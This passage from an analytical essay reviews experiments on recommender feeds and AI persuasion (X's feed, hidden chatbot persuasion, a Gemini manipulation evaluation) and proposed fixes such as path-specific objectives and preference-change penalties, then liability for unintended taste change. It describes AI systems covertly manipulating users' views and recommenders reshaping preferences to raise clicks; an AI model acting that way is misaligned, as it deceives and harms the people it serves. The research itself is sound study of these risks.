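During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta replaced some people's algorithmic feeds on Facebook and Instagram with a chronological feed, which shows the newest posts first. These people saw quite different political content and used the platforms less, but the academics detected no effect on their political attitudes or on polarisation. This is some evidence that feeds don't change political opinions, but the experiment only tested what happens when people *stop* using an algorithmic feed.

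In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of switching from X's chronological feed to its algorithmic one, and the reverse. In the summer of 2023, they paid American users to use one of the two feeds, chosen at random, for about seven weeks. About a quarter of the participants had been using the chronological feed beforehand, and 4,965 people completed the study.

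Among that quarter, switching to the algorithmic feed made opinions on policy and current news 0.12 standard deviations more conservative. For example, those who switched were 7.4 percentage points less likely to have a positive view of the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky. Switching from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one had no significant effect on opinions. Neither switch significantly changed people's party loyalties, their feelings about the other party or their wellbeing.

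The difference between switching on and switching off may come from whom people follow. Users who switched to the algorithmic feed began following more conservative activists, whose posts would then appear in their chronological feeds too. By the end of the study, those chronological feeds contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. This could also explain the result on Facebook and Instagram, since people there may have kept following accounts that the algorithm had recommended. Gauthier and colleagues can't rule out the alternative explanation that people who choose a chronological feed have different personalities and respond differently to the same posts.

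The experiment doesn't show whether anyone at X wanted this effect. The algorithm boosted conservative posts more than liberal ones, but a similar tilt existed before Elon Musk bought the company. According to *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021), the algorithm amplified the mainstream right more than the mainstream left in six of the seven countries studied. The same 0.12 effect could come from a feed that somebody tilted on purpose or from one that drifted that way through training on clicks.

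### Hostile posts and partisan videos

Another way to study a feed is to change how much people see of one kind of post and leave the rest alone. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) did this in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, using a browser extension that reordered people's real X feeds. The extension used a language model to find posts that expressed hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic practices. For a week during the 2024 US election campaign, it moved these posts down for some participants and added more of them for others. The study had 1,256 participants, including control groups whose feeds were unchanged.

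Afterwards, participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Seeing fewer hostile posts raised their ratings by 2.1 points, and seeing more lowered them by 2.5 points. Piccardi and colleagues say each effect is about as large as three years' change in how Americans feel about the other party.

Moods changed too, but perhaps only briefly. In short surveys inside the feed, people who saw fewer hostile posts rated their anger about 5 points lower on a 100-point scale and their sadness about 4 points lower. A survey after the experiment found no significant difference, but it asked how often people had felt these emotions on social media during the past week, so it didn't measure quite the same thing.

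The reordering had no significant effect on how long people spent on X or how often they liked and reposted posts. Most participants didn't notice that the extension had affected their experience. A company that watched only its engagement figures could therefore change how its users feel about their political opponents without knowing it, as in the unnoticed feed.

On YouTube, the evidence points the other way, at least over short periods. For *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025), Liu, Hu and colleagues built a site that looked like YouTube and controlled which videos it recommended. In four experiments with nearly 9,000 participants, they detected no polarising effect from more partisan recommendations. But participants had watched for only 23 minutes on average before the survey, according to the University of Pennsylvania's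 *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*, so the result is weak evidence about what a feed might do over eleven months.

Longer exposure to particular creators can change opinions. *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025) describes an experiment that recommended creators to 4,716 Americans aged 18 to 45 during the 2024 election campaign. Some participants could also earn $20 for each of nine quizzes about the creators' non-political content. Rewarding participants for following progressive-minded creators moved their policy attitudes to the left. Because the researchers chose the creators, the experiment tested the effect of sustained viewing but not which creators a feed would have picked.

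### A small test of taste

Cheung, Shih and colleagues (2025) report one of the few direct tests of taste in *Inferring trust in recommendation systems from brain, behavioural, and physiological data*. They played 30 people ten-second extracts from songs that they had already rated. Before each extract, a recommender predicted whether the listener would like it, but the researchers had set half of the predictions to "like" and half to "dislike", whatever the listener's real taste.

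When the recommender predicted that a listener would dislike a song she actually liked, her rating fell by 0.78 on a scale from 1 to 9. When it predicted that she would like a song she disliked, her rating rose by 0.55. In a further analysis, "dislike" predictions lowered ratings more when the recommender was usually right.

Listeners gave these ratings right after a prediction, so the ratings may reflect what they expected to feel more than any lasting change in taste. The experiment also tested the effect of a label, whereas users of the unnoticed feed changed by watching many videos.

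### Persuasion on purpose

The largest effects come from conversations where one side openly tries to persuade the other. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 text conversations. In three of them, people rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed the policy with an AI system or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. The control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

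Compared with that group, the AI systems moved people about 13 points towards the position they argued for. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved people 8.3 points, and ordinary people moved them 4.7. The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. When the researchers limited an AI to messages of human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its effect better than the number of accurate claims did, and people mostly couldn't tell which claims were false.

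The fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Talking to an AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for talking to a professional canvasser.

These effects faded. Five to ten months later, Hackenburg and colleagues resurveyed 2,782 participants from the first three experiments. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to an undetectable 0.4. In the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about four and a half months later.

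People in such experiments are paid to have the conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested whether a chatbot could persuade people in more ordinary use. They built a general-purpose chatbot and gave 3,160 people four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version with a hidden instruction to argue against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. Another group used the normal chatbot during that time, then had one conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

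The hidden arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation by 0.36. In an imaginary referendum on a basic income of $1,500 a month, the open conversation would have shifted the vote by 21 percentage points and the hidden arguments by 1, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

The hidden campaign mostly failed to reach people. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of people never saw it mentioned, even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about the economy. When the subject came up, the sentences about it typically totaled 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Velez and colleagues estimate that even among the people the arguments reached, the effect was 0.068 standard deviations, only about a fifth of the open conversation's.

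Although the chatbot was restrained, people who got the hidden arguments were slightly more likely than the control group to say that it was biased or trying to persuade them. They were also slightly less willing to keep using it or to recommend it to a friend.

Election campaigns have similarly small effects. Across 59 experiments, Coppock and colleagues found that campaign advertisements had a small effect on how favourably voters saw candidates, and Velez and colleagues compare their own figure of 0.034 with that effect. Kalla and Broockman reached a similar conclusion from 49 field experiments on campaign contact in American general elections. The planned campaign in the clothing case might do better, because few people defend their taste in coats as strongly as their choice of president. But these results don't support the idea that planning alone makes a hidden campaign powerful.

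### Does the aim itself make a difference?

The hidden and open chatbots differed in much more than secrecy. The hidden one mentioned its subject in passing over several weeks, while the open one argued at length just before the final survey. To find out whether the aim or its disclosure changes the effect, researchers would have to vary that factor alone.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* comes fairly close. Google DeepMind's researchers gave Gemini 3 Pro a hidden goal, such as getting someone to prefer one of two invented food supplements. In one condition, they also told it to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear and guilt. In the other, they left out that instruction and told it not to deceive anyone.

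In conversations about public policy, instructions to manipulate raised the share of replies containing manipulative tactics from 8.8% to 30.3%, but made no significant difference to people's opinions or actions. In the other subjects, the instructions did affect some outcomes. For example, more people switched to the supplement the model was promoting when it was instructed to manipulate. The model had a goal in both conditions, so the comparison measures the effect of manipulative methods, not the effect of having a goal.

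A side experiment by Velez and colleagues suggests that the hidden campaign's main problem was reaching people, not its secrecy. They paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot and, for some of them, gave it an instruction like the campaign's, to present the subject favourably. These discussions moved opinions by 0.168 standard deviations compared with balanced ones, about five times the effect of the eight-week campaign. Three weeks later the effect was still 0.101. The campaign was about a different subject, so the comparison with it is only rough.

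*Hidden Intentions Behind Recommender Systems* (Mondragón Briseño, 2024), a master's thesis from Delft University of Technology supervised by Michael Klenk, uses simulated readers to compare book recommenders that promote certain books with one that promotes nothing. Secret promotion changed the readers' preferences by 9.79%, compared with 2.58% when the recommender promoted nothing. When readers were aware of the promotion, the change was 4.01%, and adding social influence reduced it to 3.64%. These figures are predictions that somebody could test on people.

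There is little evidence that planned influence is stronger than unplanned influence when both show people the same things. In Phillips and Shaw's survey, people saw planned influence as more controlling, but they were judging stories about it.

### The bedtime videos

In 2022, one of China's largest short-video platforms ran a campaign to get people off the app at night. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded short videos kindly telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep. For about a week, between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform ranked these videos higher for a random 10% of its users. It stopped for each user once one of the videos had appeared in their feed.

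In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) followed 200,000 users, half of them from the group the campaign targeted. During the campaign, that group used the app 14.75% *more* at night than the control group, and 2.18% more overall. Eight weeks after the campaign, its night-time use was still 3.6% higher.

Luo and colleagues think the recommender learned from the campaign. It had been showing some users few celebrity videos, so it had little data on whether they would like more. When these users responded well to the reminders, the recommender updated its estimates of their interests and began showing them more entertainment. It kept what it had learned after the platform stopped promoting the reminders.

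Several findings fit this explanation. Over the eight weeks after the campaign, the targeted users' feeds contained more videos about games, anime and sport, and fewer about books, cars and farming. The kinds of video that increased most tended to be ones celebrity fans already saw often. Live broadcasts, which were outside the altered feed, gained no viewers.

Other findings are harder to explain. The feeds changed only slightly. Games, for example, rose from 3.92% of recommendations to about 4.07%. Only about 18% of the targeted users received a reminder, compared with 2% of the control group, so the average effect implies that a single clip of under thirty seconds nearly doubled night-time use among those who saw one because of the campaign. The researchers call their effects unusually large for such a small change. They also report that the share of celebrity videos rose most among users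 who had already seen a moderate number of them, as their theory predicts, but the differences between groups are not statistically significant.

The platform intended its campaign to reduce night-time use. If the explanation is right, the campaign unintentionally led the recommender to show people more of what kept them awake. Anyone who judged the influence by the campaign's aim would then think it had reduced night-time use when it had increased it.

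The users' tastes may not have changed, though. According to the researchers, these users already liked entertainment, and the recommender detected this. Users also became more likely to watch the videos they were shown in almost every category. The researchers attribute this to better matching, but people may also have come to like what they were seeing. Viewing records can't distinguish between these explanations or show whether users were later glad they had watched.

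### Why the numbers can't simply be compared

The table lists some of the main results.

| Influence | What changed | How long it lasted | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching to X's algorithmic feed (Gauthier and colleagues) | Opinions on policy and news | 7 weeks | 0.12 standard deviations |
| Fewer hostile posts on X (Piccardi and colleagues) | Warmth towards the other party | 1 week | 2.1 points out of 100 |
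| Hidden arguments from a chatbot (Velez and colleagues) | Opinion on basic income | 8 weeks | 0.034 standard deviations |
| One open argument with a chatbot (Velez and colleagues) | Opinion on basic income | 1 conversation | 0.36 standard deviations |
| AI persuaders (Hackenburg and colleagues) | Opinions on British policies | 1 conversation | About 13 points out of 100 |
| Bedtime reminders (Luo and colleagues) | Night-time use of an app | About 1 week | 14.75% increase |

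There are several problems with dividing 0.12 by 0.034 and concluding that X's feed is three and a half times as powerful as a hidden campaign.

The most serious problem is that averages can hide what a personalised feed does. Researchers measure how far a campaign moves people in a chosen direction, but a feed may move different people in different directions. Suppose a feed moves half its users ten points towards mending their clothes and the other half ten points towards buying new ones. The average change is zero, although everyone has changed. A campaign that moves every user one point towards buying would look more powerful. X's feed had a measurable average effect partly because it favoured conservative posts overall.

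The comparison groups differ too. Researchers compare persuasion with a chat about an irrelevant topic, but usually compare one feed with another. On X, the other feed contained posts from accounts that people may have followed because of the algorithm. If years of using a feed have already changed both groups, an experiment that starts now will miss most of the feed's effect.

Timing also favours the conversations, because researchers usually measure their effects within minutes. The hidden arguments' effect was 0.099 standard deviations, nearly three times the overall figure, among participants who had an opening for a conversation about basic income in the day before the final survey. Velez and colleagues warn against reading this as cause and effect, but the result suggests that part of the gap between the hidden and open arguments comes from when researchers measured their effects.

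The total effect of an influence also depends on how many people it reaches. If only one person in a hundred would choose to have the open conversation, its 21-point effect on those people would move opinion in the whole group by 0.21 points, less than the 1 point estimated for the hidden arguments. A feed reaches its users every time they open the app, and they don't have to agree to a conversation first.

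An opinion about a current issue may be much easier to change than a long-held preference. A statement from the University of St.Gallen about the X experiment suggests that deeper political identities may take far longer to shift than a study of several weeks allows. A taste for new clothes could resemble either the opinion or the long-held preference. A seven-week change in opinion therefore doesn't show what a feed will do to someone's tastes in a year, because the effect might build up, level off or fade.

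### The experiment nobody has run

None of these studies tracked what people want for a year or more under both a feed and a deliberate campaign. Companies could have studied at least the feeds this way. In a long-running experiment, Twitter kept a randomly chosen group, including nearly two million daily active accounts, on a chronological feed, and researchers used the experiment to find out which politicians the algorithm amplified. Surveying this group and users of the algorithmic feed at the start and again several years later could have shown whether the algorithm had changed what people wanted.

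A fuller experiment would start with people who are new to an app, so that no earlier feed has influenced them. Researchers would randomly give some of them a feed trained on clicks, some a campaign with a chosen aim, and some an unpersonalised selection of videos. Every few months, they would offer each person a real choice outside the app, such as a voucher for clothes repairs or one for new clothes. They would measure how much each person's choices changed as well as the average change, and they would keep offering the choice after the videos stopped.

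Another group could watch exactly the videos that the click-trained feed had chosen for somebody else. If the live feed changed people more than the copied videos did, its ability to respond to each user would be part of the reason. The researchers could also tell half of each group what the system was trying to achieve, which would test on real people what the Delft thesis only simulated.

Even this experiment couldn't detect an effect of intent alone, because intent can affect people only through something else, such as which videos they see, how the selection adapts to them, or what they learn about its purpose.

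The experiment would also be hard to run ethically. Participants would have to agree to a possible change in their tastes, and the researchers would have to explain this without telling them so much that it altered the result.

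## Does removing the aim remove the problem?

How a company should repair a feed that changes people's tastes depends on which of the three views is right. If the wrong lies in the aim, stopping the system from pursuing such changes should be enough. If it lies in the influence, someone has to measure and limit the change, whatever the system pursues. If indifference is enough to make the influence wrong, someone has to care whether the feed gives people reasons for what they end up doing. So far researchers have mostly tried to remove the aim or limit the influence, almost entirely in simulations.

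### Looking only one step ahead

The simplest way to remove the aim is to make the system myopic. If a recommender is scored only on the next click, its score doesn't improve when it changes what its user will like tomorrow. But it can still change her preferences, as the myopic systems did in the two-topic example and in the simulations that Carroll and colleagues published in 2022.

Krueger and colleagues distinguish removing a system's incentive to change people from giving it an incentive to keep them as they are. They often prefer just to remove the incentive, since they don't want to prevent changes of mind that come from good arguments or evidence.

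Myopia can also make things worse. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of clickbait, which gets a click today but leaves the user disillusioned with the app. A system that counts only today's click will always show it. A system that plans further ahead has an incentive not to, because disillusioned users click less later, and YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. So no horizon removes every incentive to influence people. A longer one gives the system more ways to change them and more time to benefit from doing so, while a shorter one leaves later harm out of account.

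### Moving the learners around

Myopia is also easy to lose, as Krueger and colleagues found when they added an outer loop to ordinary learners. Their remedy was *context swapping*, in which several learners train in parallel, each in its own copy of the environment, and move to the next copy after every step. If a learner gives up points now to make the next round easier, another learner gets the benefit. If there are more copies than steps between the outer loop's comparisons, the outer loop decides which learners to keep before any learner returns to a copy it has improved.

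This worked in the two small games. The unwanted behaviour fell almost to its level under ordinary training, although in one setting with only ten learners, the learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Q-learning, which had sometimes failed the test even without an outer loop, now passed every time.

In the simulated news feed, adding context swapping to the outer loop made no significant difference to how fast or how far users changed. The researchers think the method doesn't suit a feed because the copies start with the same users but become different over time, so what works in one copy may not work in another.

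The two-topic example suggests another weakness of swapping. Suppose a company tests thirty versions of its app on thirty users for thirty rounds. Each version shows only one topic, and the company moves every version to a new user after each round. If only one version shows parcels, its users have never seen parcels before, so it gets 13.5 expected clicks while each of the others gets more than 20. Without swapping, it would have got the most clicks. If half the versions show parcels and each user sees the two topics alternately, the parcel versions get 19.8 expected clicks each and the mending versions 18.6, because each parcel version builds up a taste for parcels from which only the other parcel versions gain clicks.

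### Cutting the route through taste

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt change what the system is trained to maximise. They call a part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to specify how it should be and easy to harm by deliberate influence. A person's political beliefs might be an example, and so might her tastes. A *path-specific objective* credits the system with every effect of its action on the score except those that run through the delicate part. The system picks the action *a* that maximises

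U(*a*, with *Z* as it would be under *ā*).

Here *U* is the expected score, *Z* is the delicate part, and *ā* is a default action. Designers can estimate *Z* by simulating a recommender they trust, by assuming a rule for how tastes usually develop, or by treating tastes as fixed at what they are now.

The researchers illustrate this with a system trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns 1 point. The short way earns 10, but a person is standing on it, next to a river. An ordinary system pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. If the person's position counts as delicate, the system calculates as if a push would leave the person on the path. Pushing then gains nothing, so the system goes the long way round. If the person has already fallen in for some other reason, it takes the short way.

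This is very close to what the intent view requires. A path-specific objective excludes any effect the system's choices have on its score through the user's taste, so the system can't intend, in Ward and colleagues' sense, to change anyone's taste. In the two-topic example, a long-horizon system trained this way would treat the user's tastes as fixed and show mending, rather than showing parcels to build a taste for them. But each mending video would make her more likely to click on the next one. And if a glitch showed her four parcel videos first, the system would treat her new taste as fixed and keep showing parcels.

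Farquhar and colleagues got a similar result when they tried their method on Krueger and colleagues' news feed. They treated users' interests as delicate, but not their loyalty, because they saw nothing wrong with earning loyalty through good service. Interests drifted more slowly than under ordinary training, with no real loss of accuracy, but they still drifted. Even a recommender that picked articles at random caused some drift, because the simulated users became more interested in whatever they saw. An accurate recommender shows people the same topics repeatedly, so it causes more drift whatever its incentives are.

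Removing the incentive is therefore enough only if the delicate part is also *stable*, meaning that influence without an aim is unlikely to do harm. The researchers compare something stable to a puzzle box that opens under the right pressure in the right places but survives being used as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs might be fairly stable, because people already cope with pressure from many directions. But stability could fail, they add, if the content that most interests someone, given her present views, happens to be the content that would radicalise her. A system with no incentive to radicalise her would still show it to her.

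A defender of the intent view can accept all this and say that the path-specific system doesn't manipulate anyone, and that the company has to justify the remaining drift in users' tastes like any other side effect. That is consistent, but it offers little to a user who would rather have kept her old taste. People who think indifference to people's reasons is enough for manipulation should be even less satisfied. The repaired system still picks videos for clicks, whether or not they give anyone a reason to change, and engineers have now trained it to ignore its own effect on people's tastes.

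### Predict, compare, penalise

In their 2022 paper, Carroll and colleagues try to control the preference change itself. They train a model on records of what past recommenders showed people and what those people chose. The model estimates a user's current preferences from her history and uses them to predict her next choice. To forecast the effect of a new recommender, the researchers let it make recommendations to simulated users. After each recommendation, the model predicts the user's choice, adds it to her history, and updates its estimate of her preferences. A company could do this before showing the new recommender to real users.

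They then compare the forecast with two sets of preferences they consider safe, the ones people started with and the ones people would have developed under a recommender that picked at random. They measure the distance by how much less people would value their choices under the safe preferences than under the ones they actually developed. Finally, the researchers train a recommender on the sum of the values under all three sets of preferences, so that it loses points for getting people to choose things they would otherwise have disliked.

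| Recommender | Value by preferences at the time | Value by original preferences | Value by preferences under a random recommender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The penalty raised the long-horizon system's value, measured by people's original preferences, from −0.08 to 6.21. It also reduced engagement from 7.49 to 5.28, or about 30%. The researchers call this loss slight, but any company would notice it.

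The researchers trained and evaluated the systems behind these figures with full knowledge of how the simulated users change. When they evaluated the same systems with their learned model, the ordinary system's estimated value by original preferences was 1.28. This estimate understated how bad the system was, though the penalised system still ranked well ahead. With real people, a company could check the model's predictions against their actual choices, but it could never check the estimates against their true preferences.

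### Compared with what?

A penalty on preference change needs a baseline, and none of the options is neutral. If the baseline is people's original preferences, every change counts against the system, including welcome ones. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) warns that systems which hold users to their past preferences will fit a changing world less and less well. A random recommender lets people change, but it still selects what they see. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) audits X against the chronological feed, but X's algorithm affects that feed too, by changing whom people follow.

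The choice of baseline can reverse the verdict. The table shows the user in the two-topic example after thirty rounds of different feeds. The last two columns add up the differences in her two click probabilities.

| Feed | Click on mending | Click on parcels | Distance from where she started | Distance from the mixed feed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only mending | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Only parcels | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
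| Mixed, fifteen of each | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0 |

The parcel feed moves her further from her original tastes than the mending feed does. But if the baseline is instead the mixed feed, which is roughly what a random recommender would show her, the parcel feed looks almost harmless and the mending feed looks suspicious. The mixed feed also reverses her preference, and it moves her furthest of all from her original tastes.

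People's choices also change without any recommender. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two imaginary patients should get a kidney. They repeated six of the choices, both within a session and across several sessions, over up to two weeks. On average, the 404 people who completed at least three sessions changed their answer to the same question 6–20% of the time, and more often when the choice was hard. Some seemed to have simplified how they decided, and others to vary more or less at random. The researchers think an AI system should follow a considered change of mind and ignore one that comes from tiredness, but it can't reliably tell the two apart from choices alone.

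Tastes in clothes may be more or less stable than views about kidneys, but a company that attributed every reversal to its feed would still count changes that would have happened anyway. It could estimate how many by keeping some users on a different feed, but it would then have to choose that feed, which raises the baseline problem again.

### Eight goals and their faults

A company that knew exactly how each possible feed would change its users would still have to decide whether to serve the preferences they had before the change or the ones they had after it. Carroll and colleagues (2024) study this problem with an imaginary user called Bob. An AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a believer. He rates the first one at −100, but once he believes in them he rates each further one at +100. The total of his ratings is positive by the third round, so a system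 that maximizes that total converts him. The system should never show him conspiracy theories if it serves his original preferences, but it always should if it serves his later ones.

We can't tell from the ratings alone whether to favor Bob's earlier or later preferences. If the system were giving him piano lessons that he dreaded at first and came to love, the ratings could be exactly the same, and most people would favor his later preferences.

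The researchers compare eight goals that a designer might give such a system.

| What the system tries to satisfy | Main problem |
|---|---|
| Preferences at each moment | Rewards making people easier to satisfy |
| Preferences people end up with | Ignores whatever they objected to earlier |
| Original preferences | Can lock people into them |
| Preferences people would have had without the system | Gives up on helping them improve further |
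| Preferences at each moment, if they develop as they would have without the system | Often leaves almost nothing the system may do |
| Preferences at the next step only | Allows clickbait and makes the system less capable |
| Preferences the designers consider correct | Somebody has to decide which those are |
| Every set of preferences a person could come to have | Often allows only inaction |

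Serving someone's original preferences doesn't even guarantee that those preferences will stay the same. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek wants above all to be a poet, although it wouldn't make him happy. An assistant that serves this ambition gets him writing, and he comes to hate the life the assistant keeps pushing him to lead.

The last goal in the table is the researchers' own proposal. It allows a system to influence someone as long as the result is at least as good as doing nothing, judged by *every* set of preferences she could come to have. In Bob's case, only inaction meets this condition.

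Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight goals either permit questionable influence or are too cautious to be practical. Their examples are tiny, so they show that each goal can fail but not how often it would. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people help friends whose wishes change, even without a theory of how to do it. Their conclusion about the eight goals is awkward for the view that only the influence matters, because even a perfect measurement of the influence wouldn't tell a company which changes are bad.

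### Asking people how they want to change

Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, think the missing information is what users want their own preferences to be. One of the two researchers dislikes mushrooms but would like to like them. A recommender that gradually gave them that taste would cause a large but welcome change. A penalty based on what a random recommender would do can't distinguish this change from one the user would hate.

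People also care about how their preferences change. Someone may be happy to acquire a taste by trying new dishes but object to acquiring it from a feed tuned for clicks. Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender that could predict its effect on a user should ask for her consent first, much as film ratings warn viewers about content. It could also show her what it has inferred about her, such as a fondness for 1970s musicals, and ask whether she agrees.

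This proposal helps the view that only the influence matters, because it explains how two users with the same change of taste can have different complaints. It also partly answers the charge of indifference, because it requires somebody to find out what users would accept and act on the answer.

Ashton and Franklin admit that a recommender could get round the safeguard by also changing people's meta-preferences, and they don't know how easy that would be. They think meta-preferences are usually more stable. A fast-food restaurant, for example, may change what someone wants for lunch without changing her wish to be healthy. But using a feed for eleven months is very different from walking past a restaurant. A user who has come to love new clothes may also have come to think there was never anything admirable about mending. If the feed caused both changes, her approval in December is weak evidence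 that it treated her well.

### A budget for influence

One response is to limit preference change whether or not the user approves of it. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) propose *bounded influence*, which restricts how far a system may move someone's preferences from where they would be under a baseline system. They limit both the gap at each step and the sum of the gaps over the whole period.

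The details need work. Kanwal and Tran describe the cap as a limit on how fast preferences may shift, but their definition limits only the size of the gap, so a sudden jump would pass if it stayed under the cap. The budget also counts a change again in every round that it lasts. Suppose the two-topic user sees only parcels, and the baseline leaves her tastes as they were. The gaps at the start of each round add up to 9.9 over thirty rounds, but 6.75 of that comes from the second half, when her taste has already stopped changing. This may be defensible, since a lasting change matters more than a brief one, but a company would have to know that the budget counts how long a change lasts as well as how large it is.

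Their proposal also includes *reflective endorsement*, which requires that people not regret how things went when they look back at the end. On its own, this rule has the same weakness as serving the preferences people end up with, because the system has helped shape the person who looks back. The budget applies even if that person has no regrets.

Kanwal and Tran's proposal still depends on a baseline, and they acknowledge that choosing one is a moral decision. For a teaching program, the right comparison might be a human tutor. For someone with an addiction, a baseline of no intervention would protect the addiction. They present a sketch without experiments and don't specify how large the budget should be.

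A company could also ask the same people twice, before they start using the feed and again a year later, and try to avoid changes they reject either time. This would rule out some good changes, because people can't always imagine what they will come to enjoy. But it would protect a user who would have objected in January to losing her taste for mending, even if by December she was glad to have lost it.

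## Who answers for a change nobody intended?

These safeguards will come too late for some people. Suppose a user of the unnoticed feed has already spent her savings on clothes. She may want someone to accept the blame or just want her money back, and the person to blame can be different from the person who has to pay. An employer, for example, usually has to pay for damage that a careless employee does at work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. Philosophers who write about automated systems have argued mostly about blame, while courts have had to decide who must pay and who must change what they do.

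### The responsibility gap

In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn can cause harm for which nobody is responsible. He started from the common view that a person is responsible for an outcome only if she knew the relevant facts and had enough control to act differently. The maker of an ordinary machine usually meets this condition, because she decided how it would behave. But when a machine keeps learning in use, its behaviour depends on experiences its maker did not choose, and its operator can't predict what it will learn from them. Matthias concluded that society must either stop using such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept a *responsibility gap*.

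The unnoticed feed looks like a clear example. Its owner never chose to show parcel videos, and his engineers could not have predicted from the code that the feed would give a user a taste for new clothes. The user can't sensibly blame the recommender itself either.

The main reply is that people still made the decisions that mattered. They chose clicks as the score, released the system to a hundred thousand people, and kept it running. Gardeners can blame a landowner who releases rabbits on an island, even if he couldn't predict which gardens the rabbits would eat.

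This reply identifies people to question, but they may have done little wrong. The gardeners have a strong case because everyone knows what rabbits eat. Their case would be weaker if rabbits were new to science. Likewise, choosing clicks as a score is a fault only if a sensible person would have seen the danger. The fault may also be small compared with the result. A hundred thousand people's tastes have changed, and the owner's only failing may be that he never commissioned a survey.

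The owner profits from the feed and is the only person who can alter it. This mostly settles who should explain the change and put it right, but leaves it partly unresolved who deserves blame.

### Does intent pass down the chain?

Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, develops this reply into a general account of liability for AI. Hilbert divides a machine-learning system into five layers, each of which people shape deliberately:

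1. Someone specifies the objective, meaning the score the system is to maximise.
2. Developers choose the data and train the system.
3. A company releases it to a particular audience, with or without safeguards.
4. Users give it instructions.
5. People monitor the results and correct them, or fail to.

Hilbert argues that an unbroken chain of human intentions connects the first layer to every output, because no system can start learning without an objective. Adding an outer loop, or letting one model score another, only makes the chain longer. It would break only if a system replaced its objectives with ones that did not derive from any human's, which Hilbert thinks no existing system can do.

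In Hilbert's account, the parties in the chain can be culpable to different degrees, depending on how specific each one's intention was and what it knew or should have known. The grades run from purpose down to negligence, as in the Model Penal Code. Hilbert compares the developer to a dice manufacturer, who knows what will come up if a die can land only one way but has chosen only the odds if the die is fair.

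Now suppose that rolling the same number five times in a row causes some damage. A customer who rolls a fair die five times has a 1 in 1,296 chance of this. (Hilbert's figure of 0.01% is roughly the chance of rolling one particular number five times.) If 100,000 customers each roll five times, about 77 will suffer the damage. The maker can work this out in advance without knowing who they will be, so he has good reason to change the design or print a warning.

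In the case of the unnoticed feed, the owner intended to get clicks, his engineers intended to train a system that got them, and the company intended to release it. But people don't intend everything that follows from what they do intentionally. A woman who plants and waters a willow on purpose doesn't intend its roots to crack her neighbour's drain forty years later. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, whose work Hilbert draws on, held that an act can be intentional under one description and not under another. The owner's act was intentional under the description "training a feed on clicks". The same act may also be described as "changing people's taste in clothes", but it wasn't intentional under that description.

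Hilbert says someone can be liable for an output that nobody specifically intended, as long as deliberate decisions made that *category* of output a foreseeable risk. Liability then depends mostly on foreseeability. The chain leads to the owner, but whether he is culpable depends on what he should have expected.

Unlike the maker of dice, the feed's owner had no odds to calculate from. Researchers have been publishing accounts of how a feed might change people's tastes since at least 2020, so a company that launches one in 2026 can hardly call such a change unimaginable. But researchers built their simulations on the assumption that users would change, and experiments on real people have mostly found small effects on opinions. The owner seems negligent if he didn't check whether his feed changed people's tastes, but it doesn't seem fair to say he should have known what he would find.

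The company behind the delegated campaign is easier to fault. Hilbert quotes Anscombe's remark that it is nonsense to deny intending "the means you take to your chosen end". This doesn't quite show that the company intended to change tastes, because it chose the optimiser as its means but never adopted the optimiser's method as its own plan. But the company did set out to influence what people buy, and one of the first risks it should have considered is that a program set to raise sales might do so by changing what people want.

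Hilbert divides responsibility for social media feeds between the company, which could warn people about addiction and offer less addictive designs, and the adults who keep using the feeds. This division works only for known risks. If a feed's owner hasn't noticed that it is changing users' preferences, he can't warn them, so very little of the responsibility for the change can pass to users.

### After the report

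Suppose that the researchers' report on the known feed reaches the managers at the end of June, and that users' tastes change at the same rate all year. One user loses interest in mending in May, and another in October. Their losses are equal, but the managers can plead ignorance only about the first. By October, they have spent three months accepting changes in their users' tastes in exchange for clicks. Their fault has gone from negligence at most to recklessness or knowledge, although nobody has changed the system.

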